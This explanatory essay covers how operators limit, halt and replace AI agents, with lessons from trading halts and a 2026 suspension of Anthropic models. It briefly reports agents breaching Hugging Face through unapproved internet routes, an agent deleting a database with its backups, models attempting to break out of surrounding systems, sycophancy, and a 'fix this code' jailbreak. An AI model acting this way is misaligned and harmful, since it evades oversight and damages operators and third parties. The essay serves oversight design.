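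A rate limit has to apply to all the agents together. If OpenAI had allowed each of the roughly 700 agents in the attack 10 actions an hour, together they could have taken 7,000 an hour, over forty times their actual average. The limit also has to be enforced at a point the agents can't bypass. These agents reached the internet by routes OpenAI had not approved, so a limit on the approved route would not have applied to that traffic.

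The total also depends on what counts as an action. According to the passage quoted in Pixel Envy's *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, Hugging Face grouped the 17,600 actions into about 6,280 clusters. Counting clusters instead of actions gives 58 an hour. Actions also differ greatly in importance, from reading a public web page to copying a password.

Where an agent handles money, the operator can limit the size of each transaction as well as the number. If the shop's agent can make at most twenty refunds an hour of at most £50 each, the shop can lose no more than £1,000 an hour, or £3,000 if someone stops the agent after three hours. The shop can calculate this maximum in advance without predicting what will go wrong.

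### One ruinous act

Deleting PocketOS's database took a single request, so even a cap of one action an hour would have allowed it. A mandatory wait, such as Railway's 48-hour delay on deletions, lets the operator prevent the harm if the three delays add up to less than the wait. Forty-eight hours would have been enough for PocketOS, whose founder knew about the deletion within a day. A wait that short would not have helped in the incidents that Anthropic discovered weeks or months later. Waiting therefore works best when the software also notifies someone of the pending deletion.

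Another safeguard is to require a second approval. A person who had to approve every one of 163 actions an hour would have about 22 seconds for each and would probably stop reading them. If only one action in a hundred needed approval, the approver would see about 39 a day, which one person could check properly. Approval also fails when it is a formality, as Bentinck's approval of the Madras army code was. An approver needs to see what the action will do, such as "delete this volume and all its backups", not just the agent's summary of why it is needed.

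The operator first has to identify which acts are irreversible. At PocketOS, the request that deleted the database also deleted its backups, so having backups doesn't always make a deletion reversible. If the operator keeps a backup where the agent can't delete it, fewer actions need approval. An agent could also do the same damage in small steps, such as deleting a database one record at a time, so the rule has to count the total as well.

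### Governors' limits on money and war

Home governments limited how much governors could spend, but they often could not enforce the limit until the money was spent. A governor could draw a bill on London, which was a written order for an office there to pay whoever presented it. A merchant in the colony accepted the bill as payment and sent it to London to collect. If the office refused to pay, the bill had to be sent back to the colony.

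Colonel George Gawler, who became governor of South Australia in October 1838, expected his superiors to approve his spending after the fact. Parliament had allowed the colony's commissioners to borrow £200,000. Gawler spent about £320,000 in two years and seven months, over half of it in the last year. When the commissioners told him to stop drawing bills on them, he replied that he would draw on the Treasury instead. The Treasury refused to pay, and the colony went bankrupt.

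On 7 November 1840 The Spectator reported that the government had recalled Gawler and that some of his unpaid bills were about to go back to the colony. The biographical database DAAO dates his recall to 15 May 1841, 189 days later, which is probably when his successor, George Grey, took over. At the average rate of his last year, about £477 a day, Gawler would have spent some £90,000 in that time.

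If the shop's firmer limit on refunds covers only one account and the agent can pay from another, even that limit has the same weakness as the commissioners' order.

Pitt's India Act of 1784 required a kind of second approval, since most wars needed the directors' authority. Its weakness was the exception for an enemy who had begun or prepared a war, because the governor-general himself judged whether the exception applied. Wellesley went to war with Tipu of Mysore in 1799 and pointed to Tipu's dealings with the French as evidence of hostile intentions. Without the exception, a governor-general facing a real attack would have had to wait about a year for permission to respond. The act also put the foreign policy of the governments in Madras and Bombay under Calcutta, so they needed approval from another part of India rather than from London.

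Ministers could also withhold troops. They refused Frere's first request for reinforcements, then sent some in November 1878 for defence only. They could not enforce that condition once the soldiers had landed, and Frere's invasion of the Zulu kingdom began two months later. Sending none would have been a firmer limit but would have left the colonists less protected if the Zulus had attacked.

### Five seconds in Chicago, 2010

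Financial markets provide some of the best evidence on automatic halts, because exchanges record trades to the second and regulators investigate when something goes wrong. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share and futures prices fell by more than 5% within a few minutes, then recovered almost as quickly.

*The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the final report by the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission. At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a fund manager began using an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, on an exchange in Chicago. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, "without regard to price or time".

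That target was a kind of rate limit, but it rose with trading volume, so the program could sell faster as other traders rushed to trade. It sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. The firms that normally bought and resold contracts within the day could not absorb that many. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms' combined holdings never went above 6,000 contracts. By 2:45:28 the remaining orders to buy covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day.

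At that moment the exchange's software paused trading for five seconds because it had calculated that the next trades would set off a chain of automatic sell orders and push the price more than six index points. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but the exchange executed no trades. It then restarted trading with an auction like the one that opens each day. Prices steadied at once and had nearly recovered by 3:08.

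The timing suggests that the pause helped, though prices might have turned at about that point anyway. The pause did not stop the program that had been selling. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, that program continued until 2:51, by which time prices were rising. The pause probably worked by giving other people and programs time to place buy orders.

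An AI agent paused for five seconds would usually resume with the same context and carry on as before. A short pause helps only if a person or another program uses the time to check what the agent is doing or fix a problem. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that the regulators' advisers thought the five-second pause in trading had worked well, but warned that it could be too short after a major news event.

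Stopping one market did not protect the others. Between 2:40 and 3:00, over 20,000 trades in more than 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Exchanges later cancelled these trades. The New York Stock Exchange also slowed trading in a share when its price moved sharply. The CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) records a dispute about whether this helped. Critics said the slowdown sent sell orders to other exchanges where there were even fewer buyers, while defenders said it gave buyers time to come in. An operator that throttles one agent faces a similar problem if the work passes to an agent without a limit.

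### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital handled about a tenth of all trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how the firm's software for splitting customers' orders into smaller ones and sending them to exchanges went wrong on 1 August 2012.

In late July a technician installed new code on only seven of the software's eight servers. All eight still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused a setting that had once switched that function on. In 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares and had not tested the function again. After that move, the function could no longer detect when it had filled a customer's order. When the new orders reached the eighth server, they switched on the old function, and the server kept buying and selling long after it had filled them.

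Over about 45 minutes, the old function turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion it had not meant to sell. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute, and halting the software could not undo the trades it had already made.

Finding the cause was harder than detecting the problem. Senior staff saw large positions building up in one account as soon as the market opened, but the account also held other kinds of trades, so they could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. The technology team tried to find the fault while the software was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which made the problem worse because the old function then handled new orders on those servers too.

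OpenAI's return to an earlier version of GPT-4o worked because the company knew that the earlier version behaved better. But Knight's staff restored an earlier version of their software before they understood the fault. They could have disconnected the software from the market without understanding the fault, although this would also have delayed genuine customer orders. Knight had no written procedure telling staff when to disconnect it.

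The account had a position limit of $2 million, but Knight's systems did not stop trading when the account exceeded it. The main monitoring tool depended on people watching a screen. It sent no alerts and did not show the limits, and its figures fell behind when trading was heavy. If the unwanted positions had grown at a steady pace, they would have passed $2 million in about a second. An automatic halt at that level could have prevented nearly all of the loss, but the account's ordinary business might have set it off on other days. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies.

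Starting at about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that named the old function. These could have served as a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. The SEC concluded that a written procedure for double-checking the installation could have prevented the episode.

### Halt rules for trading firms

Knight's case shows the risk of relying on rules alone, because the American rule it broke, Rule 15c3-5, was already in force. The rule requires brokers to have controls that prevent erroneous orders and orders beyond preset credit or capital limits. Knight's staff reviewed the firm's controls in 2011 and decided that they complied, but the staff had mostly listed the existing controls and checked that each one worked, without asking what would happen if the routing software malfunctioned. The SEC (2013) announced a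 $12 million settlement, its first enforcement action under the rule.

British rules are more specific about halts. They appear in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), which the Financial Conduct Authority, the UK's markets regulator, last updated in October 2025. Most of these rules have a close equivalent for an AI agent.

| What a trading firm must have | What the shop could do |
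|---|---|
| Limits on price, value and size that block an order automatically | Reject any refund above £50 |
| A limit on the number of messages sent to an exchange | Accept no more than twenty refund requests an hour |
| A throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeats, until a designated member of staff turns it back on | Stop the agent after 100 refunds until a manager restarts it |
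| A "kill" function that can immediately cancel every order not yet carried out | Cancel every refund that the payment company has not yet paid |
| A check by risk staff and approval by a designated person before a blocked order can go ahead | Have the finance team check a £500 refund and a manager approve it |
| Alerts within five seconds of unexpected trading | Alert staff when refunds suddenly rise |

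The firm must also know which program and which trader or client sent each order. Otherwise, it could only cancel everything or guess which orders to cancel. Knight's staff had a similar difficulty with the account that mixed several kinds of trades.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator, reviewed firms' limits in 2024, after a sudden crash in Nordic markets in 2022. Most firms had limits, but their practices varied and were not always robust. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) therefore distinguishes between soft and hard blocks. A soft block warns the trader, who may still go ahead, preferably after a deliberate step such as re-entering the order. Traders must not be able to override a hard block on their own or get round it by splitting a large order into smaller ones.

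ESMA also expects firms to add up the small orders that a program makes from a large one, partly to catch programs stuck in a loop. That check could have caught Knight's fault, because the trades quickly exceeded the total of the 212 customer orders. The briefing, which is not binding, also says that firms using another company's software should be able to suspend trading without that company's consent. Likewise, if the shop's agent ran on another company's servers, the shop should be able to cut off the agent's access to payments without waiting for that company's support staff.

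### Missed harm and false alarms

Harmful runs are rare, so even an accurate automatic halt can stop far more harmless runs than harmful ones. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs among 141,006. Suppose a monitor caught all six but wrongly stopped 1% of the harmless runs. It would stop about 1,410 harmless runs, and only one halt in 236 would be correct. If it wrongly stopped only one harmless run in 10,000, it would stop about 14 of them, and 30% of its halts would be correct. But making a monitor less sensitive usually makes it miss more harmful runs.

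Frequent false alarms also lead people to ignore real ones. Knight's staff routinely ignored the kind of email that could have warned them. An automatic halt avoids this problem at first, but if it keeps stopping good work, someone is likely to raise the limit or turn it off.

How sensitive a halt should be depends on how much harm a false stop does, and exchanges have limited that harm by keeping many pauses short. When Chicago futures reopened after one midweek closure, trading paused 40 times in the first six minutes, according to BloombergQuint's *Flood of U.S. Futures Selling Forces CME Group to Halt Trading*. No one had to approve each restart. Larger moves bring longer halts. CME Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a two-minute pause when S&P 500 futures move more than 3.5% within an hour outside American trading hours. Prices cannot move more than 7% in either direction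 during those hours.

An operator could treat an AI agent in a similar way. An unusual burst of refunds might slow the agent down and alert a member of staff. If the burst continued, the software could pause the agent for a few minutes while another program checked the latest refunds. Only a large refund total would stop the agent until a manager restarted it. Early warnings could then be fairly sensitive, because a false alarm would do little harm. This approach would not work for a deletion that takes nine seconds, which must be blocked from the start.

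### What AI companies and operators limit

Companies that sell access to AI models commonly limit how many requests a customer can send in a minute and how much text the model can process. Many also let customers set a monthly spending limit. Some services have tightened these caps. In *Weakly Link 26/17*, the software blogger beny23 quotes GitHub, which sells an AI coding assistant, announcing new rate limits for individual customers in spring 2026.

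Rate limits mainly share out computing power and control costs. They can slow an agent down or stop one that is stuck in a loop, but they measure how much the agent uses the model, not what it does with its tools. A request to delete a database may use no more of the allowance than a request to read a file. A customer who pays for a higher limit gets a faster agent, even if no one is watching it more closely.

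Agent software adds its own limits, such as a maximum number of steps for a task or OpenClaw's default of five active sub-agents for each parent. These limits apply more directly to the agent's actions, but they still treat every step alike.

To reduce harm, an operator therefore has to set most of the limits on the tools and accounts the agent uses. The shop's bank can cap payments, its email service can cap daily messages, and its database can let the agent read records but not delete them. These limits hold even if the agent switches to another model or its instructions drop out of its context. But someone has to choose them for each job, and a limit that suits an ordinary day may stop the agent halfway through a busy one.

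## What if stopping the agent is costly?

An operator who can stop an agent in a second may still be right to leave it running. Stopping it is worthwhile when the harm this is likely to prevent outweighs the disruption it causes, and a weak warning often doesn't justify that disruption. Reversing a stop can also take weeks, even if making it took seconds.

In June 2026, a US government order led Anthropic to switch off two of its models for every customer. The company did it in one evening. The more widely used model stayed off for more than eighteen days.

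### What a stop costs

The most obvious loss is the work the agent would have done. If the shop's agent handles twenty refunds an hour and the shop pauses it for four hours, eighty customers have to wait or staff have to process their refunds by hand. The loss grows with the length of the pause.

A transaction left half done can be worse than one that never began. If an agent is stopped after cancelling a customer's order but before paying the refund, the customer has neither the goods nor the money until someone notices. A grace period like OpenClaw's can let the agent finish both steps. Programmers can also pair each step with one that reverses it, where that is possible.

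Other services may depend on the agent. The shop's warehouse might hold returned goods until the agent confirms each refund, and after a day or two without the agent, it could run out of room for deliveries. The person who stops the agent may not know that the warehouse depends on it.

Restarting the agent also takes time. If the alarm was real, someone has to find the fault, correct it and test the corrected agent on old cases before working through the backlog. A one-minute pause can lead to two days of testing if nobody knows why the agent misbehaved.

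### Switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. The two share an underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had safeguards meant to block dangerous cybersecurity requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of organisations in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software.

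Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, then mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and they encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

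| Date in 2026 (US Eastern time) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 11 June | Jassy tells Bessent about the jailbreak |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a source at the company |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | The government's written order arrives |
| 12 June, 9:59 p.m. | Fable 5 stops answering |
| 14 June | Senior technical staff from Anthropic are in Washington for talks |
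| 16 June | The talks end without a deal |
| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns |

The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, issued the order under export controls, the rules on what American companies may send abroad. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model. This applied to foreigners living in the United States and even to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

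The order did not forbid Americans to use the models, but it took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so the company disabled both models for everyone. To stop just part of a service, an operator needs records that show which part to stop. The AI Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend particular accounts, but that ability would not have helped Anthropic unless it had recorded its users' nationality.

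Willison (2026) had a script sending Fable 5 a short greeting roughly once a minute, so the time of the shutdown is known to within about a minute. Fable 5 replied just before 9:58 p.m. and returned an error at 9:59, four hours and 38 minutes after the letter arrived. The command probably took very little of that time. Anthropic had to work out what the order required, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was trying to talk officials out of it.

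Getting Fable 5 back took nearly a hundred times as long. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and blocks dangerous ones, which government researchers tested. It also negotiated over how to judge future jailbreaks. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic could release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners" (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that these were more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed off for another five days.

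Some of the disruption from the stop continued after the model came back. Anthropic says that in over 99% of cases the new classifier blocks the technique Amazon reported, but that it also flags more harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users found the model more restricted on coding and that it refused basic questions about biology.

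### What customers lost and what they used instead

The timing limited the damage, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few businesses can have come to depend on it. Gartner's *Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Suspensions Are a Sovereignty Warning Bell* also makes this point. The same order a year after the release would probably have been far more disruptive.

Anthropic's other models kept working, and the error message directed users to Opus 4.8. At Every, a newsletter and software company, one manager went back to Opus 4.8, while another manager and an engineer returned to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The Next Web reports that developers who had been evaluating Fable 5 fell back on the older Opus models or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and calls this a significant downgrade for coding-heavy work.

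Some customers also lost money. Many had upgraded their subscriptions to try Fable 5, which Anthropic had included in paid plans for a limited time. VTC News' Vietnamese report *Người dùng Claude Fable 5 chật vật đòi tiền từ Anthropic* says the company offered partial refunds only to people who had bought or upgraded a plan between 9 and 14 June. Customers in the European Union had more success than Americans in getting refunds, because EU law gives them fourteen days to cancel a digital service.

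The loss of Mythos 5 may have mattered more per user, because the organisations that had it were using it to find security flaws before attackers did. About 200 organisations had access to some version of Mythos through Glasswing, but Anthropic had given fewer of them Mythos 5 itself. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* says that selected American partners kept the earlier preview version. So they could keep looking for flaws with a somewhat older tool.

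Foreign users had no part in the dispute. Alistair Carns, a British member of Parliament, wrote that British researchers had been studying the model, companies testing it and hospitals piloting it when "a foreign government" switched it off, according to CXM (2026). Carns named no hospital, and a pilot of Fable 5 could have been only three days old. But the order would have applied equally to a hospital that had used the model for years.

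### Was the order justified?

Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 some code with known security flaws. It refused to review the code for security problems but wrote patches when they asked it to "fix this code". Kahn (2026), in *'Fix this code'*, takes this account from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist whom Anthropic had asked to review Amazon's report. A model has to find a flaw before it can fix it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for flaws to exploit. Moussouris argued that defenders need this kind of help and that removing it would only make the model worse for defence.

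Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models. Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, all found the flaws Fable 5 had found. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. About 100 security professionals signed an open letter that made a similar argument and asked the government to withdraw the order.

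These results matter because the benefit of a stop is the harm it prevents, which can be much less than the harm a model could do. If attackers could get the same help from a dozen other models, switching off one would hardly have slowed them down. Anthropic had an obvious interest in the result and chose Moussouris as a reviewer. But several of the models it named were public, so others could repeat the comparison, and some signers of the letter worked for competitors such as Google.

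Officials described Anthropic's behavior differently. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said Amodei had dismissed the jailbreak as a minor risk and refused to fix it, according to Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that none of this would have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access. Anthropic complains in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials gave only verbal evidence and that their letter did not explain the danger.

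If the official's account is right, a voluntary pause of a day or two while both sides tested the jailbreak could have spared customers most of the eighteen days. But Anthropic would have had to trust the government to let it resume, and the two had been fighting over a military contract for months.

The jailbreak may not have been the only reason for the order. Semafor reported that officials suspected Chinese access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out, and that a South Korean telecommunications company with access to Mythos had worried officials. Tests of the jailbreak do not address that concern, but a narrower measure might have. A source close to Anthropic said it had quickly cut off a telecommunications company several weeks earlier, when the government asked.

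The order had support outside the administration. According to the law firm Steptoe, Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat, said he agreed with the government and called the reach of such models into federal and financial systems "very concerning."

The order's legal basis was weak. Under these rules, an American company "exports" technology if it releases the technology or its source code to a foreigner, even inside the United States. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a Fable 5 user sees only the model's answers, never its weights or code, and that the Commerce Department had previously treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. The department might reply that a foreign company could copy much of a model's ability by collecting enough of its answers. The essay considers that reply but still finds the order's legal backing uncertain.

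The government also made the decision without the usual discussion between departments. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that the rules did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026). Skipping the review saved time, but it also meant one less chance for someone to ask whether Anthropic could tell foreign users from American ones.

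On the public evidence, the jailbreak might have justified a short pause while specialists checked it, but it did not justify withdrawing Fable 5 from everyone for eighteen days. Secret evidence about Chinese access could change that judgement for Mythos 5, but it would be a weaker reason to withdraw Fable 5, which anyone could already use with its safeguards on.

### When does stopping pay?

An operator has to decide before knowing whether an alarm is real. On average, stopping saves money if

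chance the alarm is real × further loss if it is × share of that loss a stop would prevent > cost of stopping

Suppose an alarm has a 5% chance of being real. If it is real, the agent will do $2 million of damage unless someone intervenes. A full stop would prevent all of it but cost $200,000 in lost work and retesting. The expected saving is 5% of $2 million, or $100,000, which is less than the stop would cost. An operator who can only stop the agent fully or keep it running should keep it running.

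A throttle may still be worth using. If it costs $40,000 and prevents 60% of the loss, it saves an average of $60,000.

| Choice | Cost of acting | Expected loss that remains | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep running | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Throttle | $40,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Stop | $200,000 | $0 | $200,000 |

The best choice depends on how likely the alarm is to be real. With these figures, doing nothing is best below about 3.3%, the throttle is best from there to 20%, and stopping is best above 20%. Without a throttle, stopping is better than doing nothing above 10%.

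A faster stop makes it sensible to act on weaker evidence. If half the damage were done before the order arrived, stopping could save only $1 million, and it would be better than doing nothing only if the chance of real trouble were above 20%, rather than 10%. The problem was much worse for a home government whose order spent months at sea.

Being able to restart quickly can matter even more. Suppose the $200,000 is the cost of eight hours offline at $25,000 an hour, and staff can tell within an hour whether the alarm is false. They pause the agent, check it and let it resume if nothing is wrong. The pause costs $25,000 in the 95% of cases where the alarm is false and $200,000 in the other 5%, an average of about $34,000. That is well below the $100,000 it saves, so the pause is worth ordering even when a full eight-hour stop is not. The calculation assumes the check gives the right answer.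 OpenAI's staff looked into the alert of 27 June and decided the run could continue.

These averages suit a large company that handles many small alarms. A business that a $2 million loss would bankrupt has good reason to stop the agent at a chance below 10%, much as people buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. The 5% is also a guess, and staff facing a deadline may guess too low.

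The people who decide whether to stop an agent also may not bear all the consequences. An operator who ignores the damage its agent could do to other organisations will stop it too rarely, as OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face illustrates. A government will order companies to stop their agents too often, because the companies and their customers suffer the interruption, while officials are likely to be blamed if they let an agent run and an attack follows.

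### Why people wait when restarting is expensive

In 1989 the economist Avinash Dixit worked out how the cost of restarting affects the decision to stop. *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty* considers a firm whose product's price moves unpredictably. The firm pays a lump sum to enter the market and may pay another to leave. If it leaves and the price recovers, it has to pay the entry cost again to return.

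Dixit showed that the firm should stay open even when the price is somewhat below its running costs, because it can then benefit if the price recovers without paying to enter again. In one of his examples, the firm's running costs are 1 a year, entry costs 4 and leaving is free. With an interest rate of 2.5% and a price that varies by about 10% a year, the firm should stay until the price falls to about 0.77. After leaving, it should return only when the price reaches about 1.47.

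Between those two prices, the firm keeps doing what it was doing. An open firm stays open at a price of 0.9, and a closed one stays closed at 1.3. Dixit found that even small entry and exit costs produce a wide gap between the two prices.

The same reasoning applies to an AI agent that is slow to restart. If turning it back on takes three weeks of testing and negotiation, its operator has good reason to tolerate problems that would justify a pause if the pause could be short. Once it is off, the operator also has reason to wait for strong evidence before restarting it. Grey's slow return to the Cape gave colonial ministers a similar reason to hesitate.

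Dixit's firm can reasonably wait because it loses money gradually and can still leave next year. An agent might do irreversible harm, such as deleting a database, while its operator waits for better evidence. Dixit's result is therefore a better guide to an agent that is wasting money or doing mediocre work than to one that may be about to cause a disaster. The result also suggests that an operator who wants staff to stop agents promptly should make restarting easy. Staff wait because restarting is hard, and telling them to be cautious doesn't make it easier.

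### Two difficult replacements

On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. The Pentagon had wanted to use them for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). The Pentagon and other agencies that relied on the models got six months to phase them out.

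To replace Claude, agency staff had to find every system that used it, choose another company's model, test that model and get permission to use it with sensitive information. Military contractors had to do the same for their Pentagon work.

Nearly four months after the order, parts of the National Security Agency, which belongs to the Defense Department, still had access to Anthropic's newest model. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that they lost it only with the June restrictions. The delay probably had other causes besides slow replacement, since Anthropic was challenging the Pentagon's measures in court and the agency was particularly interested in what Mythos could do.

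In February the government gave its own departments six months, but in June it gave Anthropic 90 minutes. It could defend the difference because the February quarrel was about contract terms, while officials believed the danger in June was immediate. But the government would also have borne much of the disruption from a sudden stop in February, while Anthropic's customers bore most of it in June.

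OpenAI replaced GPT-4o quickly, but the change did not last. On 7 August 2025 it launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu of models. Many users objected, some because they had built their working routines around the old model and others because they missed its warmer manner. On the first day, a fault in the software that chose between versions of GPT-5 also made the new model seem worse than it was. By the next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying subscribers, and within days they could use it again.

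OpenAI still had the old model to go back to, as it did in the April rollback. It had treated the two models as interchangeable for ChatGPT's users, many of whom disagreed. A company can much more easily measure whether a new model is better at mathematics or coding than whether people will miss the old one.

However, a model's popularity is a poor guide to whether it should stay. OpenAI had to reduce GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, and some users may have wanted the model back partly because it was agreeable. An operator may hesitate to withdraw a model that users are attached to, even for a good reason. OpenAI did not remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT until February 2026, after giving two weeks' notice. It said that by then only about 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day.

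### Do fallback models and rehearsals solve the problem?

An operator can reduce the cost of stopping by preparing for it. In the earlier example, suppose a tested fallback model cuts the cost of a full stop from $200,000 to $50,000. With a 5% chance that the alarm is real, stopping now saves an average of $100,000, or $50,000 after subtracting the cost of the stop. That is $30,000 better than the throttle, so the fallback is worth up to $30,000 for each alarm of this kind that the operator expects.

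The Fable 5 suspension showed why it matters to test a fallback beforehand. Kondratiuk (2026), in *Fable 5 Went Dark Friday Night*, describes moving an important piece of work to a backup model the next day. The prompts needed restructuring, and the backup wrote its requests to tools in a different format. One step did nothing and produced no error message, and the rest of the work carried on. A reader commented that an outage at least "fails loud", whereas people can easily miss a fault like this. If the shop's fallback wrote refund requests in a format that the payment software ignored, customers could be promised refunds that never arrived.

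Gartner therefore advises companies not to rely on Anthropic's automatic switch to an older model. It recommends deciding in advance which jobs can move to an approved alternative, and pausing those for which lower quality or different behaviour would be unacceptable. Companies should start with important jobs in which the agent acts with little supervision.

A rehearsal can reveal problems before a real stop happens. A user whom the technology publisher O'Reilly calls Gene had planned ten days of practice at running a project without Fable 5. He had Fable 5 update the documentation and write the answers to a set of tests. He then planned to give a fresh session of Opus only the project's files and documents and see whether it could pass the tests without help. The government's order came about a day in. Two of the project's agents dropped to Opus 4.8 mid-conversation, and Gene declared an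 emergency and shut off five timers.

Other industries run such rehearsals on live systems. Netflix's Chaos Monkey program shuts down some of the company's servers at random during working hours, so that engineers are at their desks when they find out what breaks. The shop could similarly pause its agent for an hour on a quiet morning to learn whether the fallback works and the warehouse keeps running.

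A fallback also has to be unaffected by whatever caused the stop. Opus 4.8 was available in June because the order named only Fable 5 and Mythos 5. But the agencies that Trump had told in February to stop using all Anthropic models couldn't use it as a fallback. They needed a model from another company, which is likely to differ more from the original and so need more testing. If the operator stopped the agent because the model behaved badly, an older model from the same family may well have the same fault.

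For some jobs no other model is good enough, and Gartner warns that this work may have to go back to people. They can take it over only if they have the time and still know how to do it. The shop could have two clerks handle a few refunds by hand every week. This would cost a little in wages, but the clerks would be ready to take over if the shop had to stop its agent on a busy day.

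## What if the agent's accumulated state matters?

Replacing an AI agent removes a fault only if the replacement does not inherit the part of the state that caused it. An operator can copy nearly everything an agent has recorded, which no home government could do with a governor, but the copy may contain bad habits as well as useful knowledge. Wiping the record loses that knowledge and does not remove a fault in the model's weights.

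### Five layers of state

An agent's state has five layers: the model's weights, the current context, stored memory (notes and records the agent can look up later), permissions, and whatever the agent has left in the world, such as files, payments and promises to people.

Suppose the shop's agent starts paying refunds before customers have returned the goods. The model may tend to skip checks, or a customer's message in the context may have misled it. Its memory may contain a false note that the warehouse has already checked every return. The payment software may let it pay too early, or an earlier agent may have marked the goods as returned in the stock records. Changing the model would deal with the first cause but might do nothing about the others.

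| Layer | Restart | New instance, same weights | New version | Different model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Same | Same | Changed, often only in part | Different |
| Context | Lost unless the software saved it | Empty unless the operator copies it | Empty unless the operator copies it | Empty unless the operator copies it |
| Stored memory | Survives | Survives if the instance can open it | Survives, but the model may read it differently | Survives, but the model may read it differently |
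| Permissions | Survive until they expire or someone revokes them | Survive if it uses the same accounts | Survive if it uses the same accounts | Survive if it uses the same accounts |
| Things left in the world | Survive | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The context is the least predictable layer. OpenClaw can resume interrupted sub-agents from saved conversations after a restart, yet Yue's agent apparently lost her instruction to wait from its context while it was still running. Operators can't rely on a restart to clear anything unless they know what their software saves.

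### The same weights bring the same tendencies

A new governor was a different person, with his own temper and opinions, but a new instance running from the same weights is more like a copy of the old governor with no memory of the colony. Given the same instructions and situation, it will tend to act as the last one did.

A restarted agent will not always do the same thing, because the software usually chooses each piece of a model's output partly at random. Anthropic's research model, for instance, stopped its attack once but carried on in most reruns. A restart can help if the fault was a rare accident or came from something in the context. But if a model has a 2% chance of making a serious mistake in each conversation, a replacement instance has the same 2% chance. Over 50 conversations, the chance of at least one more serious mistake is about 64%.

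A model's instructions and the software around it also affect how often a tendency shows. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI measured how often its models tried to break into the systems around them during ExploitGym tests. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with the instructions and software that ChatGPT uses. So an operator may be able to make a model much safer without replacing its weights, but the tendency could return if somebody later ran the model with different instructions.

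### Can an agent's knowledge be written down?

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather all the knowledge they needed, because people on the spot held much of it and could not easily put it into words. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this objection. It makes old records searchable, can learn skills from recordings of experts who could not fully explain what they do, and finds patterns nobody knew about. A shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but a chain can now learn this from its sales data.

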